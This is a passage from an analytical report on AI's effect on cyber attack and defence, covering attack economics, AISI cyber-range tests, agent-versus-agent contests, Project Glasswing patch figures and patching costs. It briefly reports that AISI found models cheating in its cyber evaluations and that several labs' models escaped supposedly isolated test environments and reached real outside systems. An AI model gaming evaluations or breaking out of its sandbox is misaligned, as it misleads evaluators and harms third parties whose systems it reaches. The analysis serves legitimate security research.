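One objection is that cheaper attacks wouldn't change much, because attackers could already do much more damage than they do but hold back to avoid provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to maintain when more people can attack, and that attackers can't always predict the damage. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

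The objection also explains only part of the old pattern. Fear of a government response may protect pipelines and power stations, but few governments would retaliate over a break-in at a 50-person company. A shortage of attackers better explains why such companies were ignored.

Murphy and Stone's claim that AI makes attackers harder to identify is still conjecture, and the 2026 cases give some reason to doubt it. The attacker in the OALABS investigation asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name and education history. Fagerland could watch the e-commerce hacker because the software that ran the agents was exposed on the internet. AI agents can keep detailed records of what their users ask for, which gives investigators a new kind of clue. But careless attackers are the most likely to be discovered, so these cases are weak evidence of how well careful ones can hide.

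### Getting paid

A more serious objection is that criminals have always found it harder to turn access into money than to break in. Making money from access can mean negotiating with victims, selling data or laundering payments. Hughes and colleagues identify this kind of dull administrative work as a key barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses. In the OALABS case, Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, but the logs contain no sign that the attacker earned anything from it.

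Ransomware figures support the objection. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects its total of ransom payments for 2025 to reach about $900 million as it identifies more of them, compared with $892 million for 2024. On that estimate, income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reported another record low among the company's clients in the second quarter of 2026, with only 15% paying when criminals had stolen data without locking it.

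Other data show less of a decline. The survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. Victims who can't use their files have more reason to pay than those who face only a leak, so a shift towards pure data theft could lower the overall payment rate even if locked-out victims are as likely to pay as before.

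Lower income per victim doesn't restore the old protection if the cost of attacking falls faster. In the earlier example, the $200 attempt would still be profitable on average unless collecting the $20,000 after a successful break-in cost more than $16,000. A limit on the number of victims attackers can handle would matter more. If a gang has the staff to negotiate with only ten victims a month, it will choose the ten most promising, and small companies may again escape the ransom demand until AI takes over the negotiating as well.

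Small organisations could suffer from break-ins even when the attackers earn little. Murphy and Stone report that WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. An inexperienced attacker who never earns anything can also do a lot of damage.

It is harder to tell whether criminals are moving towards smaller victims, and whether AI is the reason. In *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026), Poddar reports Chainalysis data showing that the price of ready-made access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Cheaper break-ins could explain the fall, but so could weaker demand from buyers who expect fewer ransoms. Poddar also notes that large organisations were refusing to pay, which would push criminals towards smaller ones even without AI. However, the latest figures on victims' size, from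 Coveware's cases in Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026), show that companies with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14% to 19% of cases in the second quarter of 2026.

### Earlier tools

Attack tools have been getting easier to use for decades without causing a general collapse. Hughes and colleagues describe how criminals began selling tools, and then complete services, to customers who could not have built them. By the time AI arrived, much of cybercrime was already automated and needed little skill. New schemes also tend to run into limits as criminals compete for the same victims and defenders respond. This history is a good reason to doubt that damage will rise as much as the cost of attacks falls.

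But the older tools mostly repeated the same attack on many similar systems. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents differ because they can adapt to a system they haven't seen before. If so, unusual systems have lost a protection they had against the earlier tools, and the calm of past decades is weaker evidence of what will happen to them. The e-commerce campaign supports the claim about adaptation. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and got in through a control panel after hours of trial and error. But that system was on the public internet. It is still unclear how much it would cost to have an agent study a twenty-year-old medical scanner, or whether any criminal would find it worth the trouble.

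## Laboratory tests of attack and defence skill

Investigators see only some real attacks, and they often can't tell how many attempts failed or how much of the work a person did rather than an AI. In a laboratory, testers choose the network, count every attempt and record its cost. Attack is easier to score than defence, because an attacker either reaches the target or doesn't, while a defender has to keep a system both safe and working. The best-documented tests of 2026 measured attack.

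### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack or defence. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, attempts on these ranges start with the attacker already having access to the network, so a success doesn't show that the model could have got in from outside.

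At the start of 2026, the best public AI model could complete more than half of an attack on a simulated company network, and nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, but no public model completed the whole attack. These results come from a March report by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the computer security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

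In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's ranges, so the gains weren't limited to one company's models. The May result in the table comes from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), and the July results come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

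| Model tested on The Last Ones | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| Leading closed US models | July | up to 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The average number of steps is a better guide because it also includes the failed attempts.

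Some attempts may also have failed because AISI limited their length. In the April tests, it stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model continue. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. In July, AISI reported finding cheating by models in all its cyber capability evaluations.

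### The industrial range

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI warned at the time that the failure didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

A month later, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

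In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A model's failure on one of these ranges is therefore weak evidence about what attackers will be able to do a few months later.

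Success on Cooling Tower is also limited evidence about real plants. It shows that a model can complete a simulation that experts built with a path to the end. A factory may have undocumented controllers that behave differently from any simulation.

### A model anyone can download

Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the company's supervision. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it together in July. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's score in the April results, so it was a few months behind the best closed models.

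Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

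This limitation protects well-maintained systems more than neglected ones. To attack a fully updated browser, someone has to find a new flaw and write an exploit for it. A system that has gone years without updates may have flaws with exploits already in circulation, so an attacker has less need for a model that can write one. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns seen so far used familiar weaknesses, including unpatched systems and default passwords.

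The testers ran the closed models with their safeguards disabled, so a member of the public would probably get weaker results from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so its lower score may be closer to what an ordinary criminal could achieve.

### The hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on a harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to break in. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

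| Model tested on Zero Energy | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Luck is unlikely to explain the model's twelve successes in twelve runs, since that would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%.

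The conditions favoured the models, however. AISI had disabled the safeguards meant to make the public versions refuse such work. It had also turned off one group of Windows protections, which did not work well inside the simulation. The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intruder. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

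That error may matter a lot, because in the earlier example of a five-stage attack, an intruder who skips one stage succeeds twice as often. AISI did not design Zero Energy to measure how much skipping the stage helped. On the other hand, AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

The test had no live defenders, so it is a poor guide to how a model would fare against a bank with a round-the-clock security team. The NCSC found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If that is still true, a good team would often have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and shut it out. But many small organisations have nobody watching their networks overnight. For them, the lack of live defenders is fairly realistic, and their networks are probably easier to attack than one that government experts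 reviewed.

An attack this cheap could be profitable even if it usually failed. If real defenders stopped 19 out of every 20 attempts, at $168 each, a success would cost on average about $3,400 in AI use. That is less than the $5,000 a specialist's single attempt cost in the small-company example. A criminal would also have to get around the safeguards or find a model without them, which the $168 doesn't include.

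### Sudden success and steady progress

GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy test in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The gap is smaller on tests that cover a wider range of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that average success on a set of attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the explanation may be that a long attack fails if any essential step fails. A model that succeeds at each of 20 steps 85% of the time will complete the whole attack in 4% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete 82%. A moderate gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap when testers count only complete attacks.

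Irregular also tested the two models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Either there were too few challenges for a reliable comparison, or Irregular's difficulty ratings don't quite match how hard the challenges are for models. Success rates were also far below 100%, even on easy challenges, so a model that can reliably take over one simulated network still fails to find a usable flaw in many real products.

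Some tests in 2026 reached real systems by accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an environment the company believed was isolated. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

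These accidents are evidence that the skills carry over to real networks. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the real systems that models tried and failed to enter. They also suggest that some real organisations are easier targets than Zero Energy, since its designers tried to leave no easy way in.

### Repairing planted flaws

The best-known test of automated defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help in 54 million lines of code based on widely used open-source software. Of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, the teams together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%).

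Planted flaws let testers calculate the share that a defender misses, which nobody can do for ordinary software. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The results also combine the findings of seven systems, and a defender using only one would probably have found fewer flaws.

The shares can be put into Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of two sides searching for the same flaws. If an attacker could search as well as the seven teams combined and found exactly the same flaws, 11 would be usable, because the teams had found but not patched them. If the attacker's finds were independent of the teams', about 17 would be usable. Had the teams patched everything they found, the attacker could use none in the first case and about eight in the second. In this example, the defender would gain a lot from better repair even with no improvement in search.

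Models have improved a great deal since that final, and defenders have been trying the newer ones on their own systems. In a month-long exercise described in *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026), teams scanned code belonging to nine government organisations to fix flaws before attackers could use them. In another, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. These exercises are more realistic than DARPA's contest because they use real systems. But nobody knows how many flaws those systems contain, or therefore what share the AI missed.

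### Agents against agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI agents that attacked and defended at the same time. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams on Hack The Box, a platform for security contests. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4, and the teams received identical machines with security flaws. The platform took points away if a machine's services stopped working.

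The defending agents did better than the attacking agents only when they didn't also have to keep every service running. Without that requirement, 54% of the defending agents in the 46 team results patched at least one flaw, while 28% of the attacking agents got into the other team's machine.

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opposing machine | 13 | 28% |
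| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defender patched and kept all services available | 11 | 24% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15% |

Of the 25 defending agents that patched something, 14 failed to keep all their services available. Agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login, and some of these changes interrupted a service. An agent loses points for this in a contest, but the same mistake in a hospital could take a patient record system offline. The problem is probably worse with old systems, since there may be nobody left who knows which settings are safe to change.

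Only 15% of defenders met the strictest standard, but attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, and the other 33 stayed free of intruders. In 26 of those 33 cases, the defender failed the standard because it had patched nothing or had lost some availability.

Balassone and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the claim that AI favours attackers. They found no significant difference between the attackers' 28% and the defenders' 24%, but with so few matches, they could have missed a large one. The margin of error runs from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers. The comparison is also somewhat arbitrary, because patching one flaw doesn't protect a machine that has another. And the attackers' rate might have been higher against undefended machines, since other agents were repairing the ones they attacked.

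The rules gave defenders full administrative access to their machines from the start, while attackers began with only a network address. The short matches probably hurt attackers more, because a complete attack has several stages. Only one of the 46 attacking agents took full control of a machine. The contest wasn't fully automatic, since people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Most of these numbers would probably change with a current model, which is far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4. Two of the researchers worked at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software. The lasting lesson is that the way success is measured can decide which side appears to be ahead. Here, it depended on whether a patch that broke something counted as a success.

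### Old machines and the work of installing fixes

Zero Energy had no old systems, real users or cloud services. Its software had received updates until some time before September 2026, which makes it fairly modern compared with a hospital that takes 471 days to install a fix. An older network would probably be easier to attack because more of its flaws would be publicly known. It might also contain forgotten machines that nobody patches or monitors.

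Models might do worse against rare systems. The NCSC found in March that models did much worse in phases of an attack for which they had seen little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). A hospital's old scanner could be difficult for the same reason. This protection may already be weaker, since both Astra models did original security research on Zero Energy, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. But Zero Energy consisted of modern systems, which have far more public documentation, so the result is weak evidence about obscure ones.

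The tests leave out even more of the defender's work. In DARPA's final, a system finished its job when it submitted a working patch. In the head-to-head contest, one agent repaired one machine without needing permission. A hospital has to find every affected machine, wait for vendors to approve the fix, and arrange a time when doctors can do without the system. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

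Balassone and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to organisations with legacy systems. They suggest that future contests include some of the obstacles that slow real defenders, such as having to install patches in stages and programs that depend on incompatible versions of other software. Such a contest could measure how long it takes to protect every machine, which matters more to an organisation with old equipment than how long it takes to write a patch.

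## Field data on AI-assisted bug finding and repair

Project Glasswing has produced detailed public figures tracking the flaws AI finds in real software, from when the model first flags them to when a fix is released. Anthropic started the project on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software joined at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

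### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave these figures for the open-source work as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were real and also high or critical | 1,094 |
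| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

Nobody had yet checked 4,450 of the 6,202 candidates that the model classified as serious, so maintainers had mostly not heard of them. The 75 fixes out of 23,019 candidates therefore don't show how often maintainers fix the flaws they know about.

The rows also don't follow the same group of flaws throughout. Anthropic had sent some maintainers 1,129 reports that no person had checked, because they had asked for everything at once. Up to 175 of the 530 serious flaws come from those reports, so they were never among the 1,587 that checkers confirmed. Claude's severity rating also decides which unchecked reports count as serious, unless a security firm or maintainer has rated the flaw. The fairest figure for repair is 75 of the 530 serious flaws, or 14%.

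That figure is still too low as a forecast, because Glasswing was only 45 days old and maintainers normally had 90 days to release a fix. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that projects released without a public notice. But it accepted that the low figure partly reflected a real problem. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

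Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. The true average may be longer. If the figure covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, it can't yet include any that will take six months.

The later figures cover flaws of all severities, so the comparable May figure is Anthropic's all-severity count of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
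|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share has doubled, so the May figures did understate how much maintainers would fix. Many of the reports in the November figures were recent too, but that can't explain all of the remaining gap. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have no known patch more than five months later. The true unpatched share could be somewhat lower, since Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports and can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

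By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, according to Anthropic, so more reports got a response but no released fix than got no response at all.

### Are the reports any good?

The sharpest criticism of Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic logs the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Since early September, the ledger had gained 15 fixes, while Anthropic had found almost 12,000 more candidate flaws.

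The count of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic knows of 629 patches, and Garrity has found 442 CVE records (entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws) that trace to Anthropic. Anthropic publishes a flaw's details in the ledger only after the disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference. Garrity is right that fixes lag far behind findings by either count.

Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,650 over the same two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings, so the rise shows Claude finding the same bugs more than once. Garrity instead takes it as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. An earlier post by VulnCheck gives better evidence of that. The security firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw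 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it, and several other patches were also older than Anthropic's reports. This supports Project Zero's and Anthropic's expectation that separate searchers will often find the same flaws.

Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes already-reported bugs and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the affected code is hard to reach. Maintainers may therefore find far fewer than 94% of the reports useful.

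Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were undecided. These results don't refute the 94.2% figure, because they come from one project and VulnCheck links the reports to OSS Scanner, a newer service that skips the human check.

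Anthropic launched OSS Scanner because its own checkers could not keep up with the possible vulnerabilities its model was finding. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Projects that enrol get the model's reports immediately and check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. It may help those projects a great deal, but it offers little to projects whose maintainers are already behind.

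VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and Garrity doubts that the rest are of much use to attackers. That may be true, but private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them, so there would also be few attacks if the reporting were working.

### Owners who fix their own code

By contrast, version 150 of Mozilla's Firefox browser contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

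The work had started on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla then built its own system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The system gives a model one part of the code to search and requires it to produce a test that reproduces any bug it reports. Findings that can't be reproduced are mostly speculation, so this requirement removes much of the noise that had made earlier AI reports a burden. Mozilla also connected the search to its usual process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs to engineers, testing patches and releasing them. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla could simply switch models.

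Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Going by Mozilla's breakdown, its AI system found roughly 345 of the 423 flaws fixed in April. The rest came from outside reports and older methods such as fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

These fixes don't correspond to 423 prevented break-ins, because an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla also generally doesn't build exploits to find out which bugs would work in a real attack. It treats bugs with certain dangerous symptoms as serious and spends the time fixing them. Mozilla's logs also contained many attempts by the models to escape the browser's protections by a route human researchers had used before. All failed because Mozilla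 had since changed the design of that part of the browser instead of repairing its flaws one at a time.

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla says the team worked long days. AI made the flaws much easier to find, but Mozilla still needed engineers to fix them.

Being open source doesn't explain Glasswing's slow repairs, since Firefox is also open source and was repaired faster. Mozilla controls the code, knows how it should behave, can move engineers to urgent work, and decides when to release the next version. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings may share only Mozilla's control and knowledge of the code, and also has to deal with a report from a stranger.

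Companies that scan their own software have advantages similar to Mozilla's. Anthropic's Claude Security product reads a company's code, explains each suspected flaw and proposes a patch (*Claude Security is now in public beta*). In the product's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks patching went faster than in the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

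The comparison is rough because the 2,100 patches have no public breakdown by severity, and it is unclear how many flaws the customers found but did not fix. The figure for Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, is even harder to compare because it counts bugs found rather than fixed. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and some may have stayed unfixed for a long time.

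Some companies are trying to bring more resources to open source. By October, Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project (Poireault, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). These credits can pay for more AI work, but they don't give maintainers more time to review it.

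### What a finished fix costs

Public claims about AI and security often give the price of finding a bug, which leaves out most of the work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use the word "bugonomics" for the costs and incentives at each stage between a model's first suspicion and a released fix. They write the total as

C(total) = C(G) + C(V) + C(I) + C(R) + C(T)

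The terms stand for the stages in the table. The dollar figures are illustrative values of those terms for the campaign in which Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws.

| Term | Work | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| C(G), candidates | A model searches the code and reports suspected flaws | $5,000–20,000 |
| C(V), validation | Someone reproduces each flaw and removes false alarms and duplicates | $5,600–56,000 |
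| C(I), impact | Someone works out what an attacker could do with it | no public figure |
| C(R), repair | Someone prepares a patch, tests and an explanation | no public figure |
| C(T), maintainer's time | The maintainer sets priorities, reviews the patch and releases it | no public figure |

Anthropic submitted 112 reports to get those 22 accepted vulnerabilities, or about five for each. Some of the other 90 may have described real bugs that don't affect security, but someone still had to read them. Pesoli and colleagues assumed that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour takes between half an hour and two hours to check one report. Validation would therefore cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, compared with $227 to $909 for the AI search. They also assumed the cost of the search, so these figures are only rough estimates.

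A cheaper AI search lowers the cost of each fix only slightly if people still have to check the reports and repair the flaws. Suppose the search costs $10,000, each of the 112 reports takes an hour to check, and each of the 22 real flaws takes another 12 hours to assess, patch, review and release. At $150 an hour, the campaign costs $66,400, or about $3,000 per fix. If the search were free, a fix would still cost about $2,600. Models can also help with the later stages, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, but a maintainer who doesn't trust an AI-written patch still has to read it.

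For a volunteer, this burden is mostly unpaid time. A plausible report may require the maintainer to work through unfamiliar code, find out which versions are affected and warn dependent projects. Checking a report can take an evening even if it turns out to be a false alarm.

An attacker doesn't have to pay for the repair or the maintainer's time, but needs an exploit that works reliably. A defender can fix a flaw without proving it is dangerous, as Mozilla does. Pesoli and colleagues think this difference favours defenders in the near term. They point out that in 2024 a buyer was offering $5 million to $7 million for working iPhone attacks, far more than the cost of a suspected flaw. They also note that many attackers will keep using stolen passwords because it is easier.

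Part of that argument is now out of date. Its evidence on the cost of AI-written exploits is an experiment in which Opus 4.6 wrote two crude exploits for about $4,000, against a browser with some of its protections removed. The strongest closed models have since reached the most severe outcome on about half of the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. The attacker's most expensive stage is therefore getting cheaper quickly, but there is no sign yet of a similar fall in the time maintainers need.

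### Proofs that code is safe

Formal verification could remove defenders' need to search for some kinds of flaw. It proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. This used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it.

Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in joint work by Anthropic and the company Theorem, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The details here come from OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The team automatically converted each library's existing fuzzing tests into precise mathematical statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested program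 fail with a memory error, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and a separate program, the Rocq prover, checks them so that nobody has to read them all.

Trying to prove that programs were safe also exposed bugs, because Claude couldn't prove that an unsafe program was safe. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

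Tolmach and Klaus (2026) emphasise in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only what its specification describes. They work for a formal verification company, and they expect the difficulty to move from writing proofs to choosing what to prove. A program with no memory errors can still let someone in without a password. Code that the original tests never reach may also fall outside the proof. The team verified the libraries as compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that few office computers use, so versions for other chips would need their own proofs.

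The method also started from well-known libraries with good tests. A program that a hospital commissioned twenty years ago may have no tests and no surviving description of what it should do. Anyone verifying it would first have to reconstruct that description.

### Rewriting old code

Developers can also remove memory errors by rewriting a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most of them automatically. A lot of old software is written in C or C++, which lack this protection. Roughly two-thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic had published by 2 November were for memory errors, so rewriting could remove a large share of the flaws that models now find. It would help less with the rest, which included faulty login checks and mistakes in cryptography.

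Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests that Mythos-class models can rebuild old software in memory-safe languages, but gives no results for this. In the verification project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, which shows that it can write substantial new programs in a memory-safe language. Replacing an old program that other systems depend on is harder, because the replacement has to reproduce the old program's behaviour, sometimes including mistakes that people have learned to work around.

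The evidence is firmer that AI can help repair old code without replacing it. Two of the Firefox bugs were 15 and 20 years old. But Firefox has active maintainers, good tests and an established way of releasing updates, which many old systems lack.

### Are the flaws running out?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching eventually favours defence because the flaws run out. None of the field data shows them running out yet. After its April fixes, Mozilla said it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Anthropic added about 3,100 candidate flaws in open-source software between late May and early September, and about 11,800 in the next two months.

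Better tools also keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that a team at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws. The team found about 300 using older GPT models, about 600 after organising the models' work better, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up.

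These numbers can't settle the question, because the models and methods improved during the search. A better test would be to repeat the same search on the same code after the repairs and see whether it finds less. There is a small hint that it might: more than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger duplicate another finding, which could happen if the models were starting to exhaust what they can find in some projects. But one mistake can also cause several different crashes, which would produce duplicates however many flaws remained.

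Programmers are adding new flaws at the same time. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check code before they release it, and Mozilla planned to scan every change to Firefox as engineers submit it. If such checks become common, new code should contain fewer flaws that current models can find. The total number of flaws could still grow if AI leads people to write much more code. Glasswing's published totals don't separate new flaws from old ones.

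Fixing every flaw in the newest version of a program doesn't fix older copies. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers have fixed it, but a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its maker sends out an update and the owner installs it. Anthropic gives the same warning about its count of patches.

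Faster discovery also creates more work for the people who install fixes. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 flaws in April and 622 in July, by WeLiveSecurity's count. A hospital that was already months behind has to add those fixes to its backlog.

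## Field data on how fast flaws are attacked and patched

A growing backlog of fixes is dangerous mainly if attackers exploit the flaws before owners install the fixes. Security companies have measured for years how quickly attackers and owners act. Attackers have become much faster since 2018, and owners became slower in 2025, but most of these figures date from before attackers made much use of AI agents.

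### How an average can fall below zero

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes the best-known figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Its "mean time to exploit" is the average time from the release of a fix for a flaw to the first known attack on it.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| Start of 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
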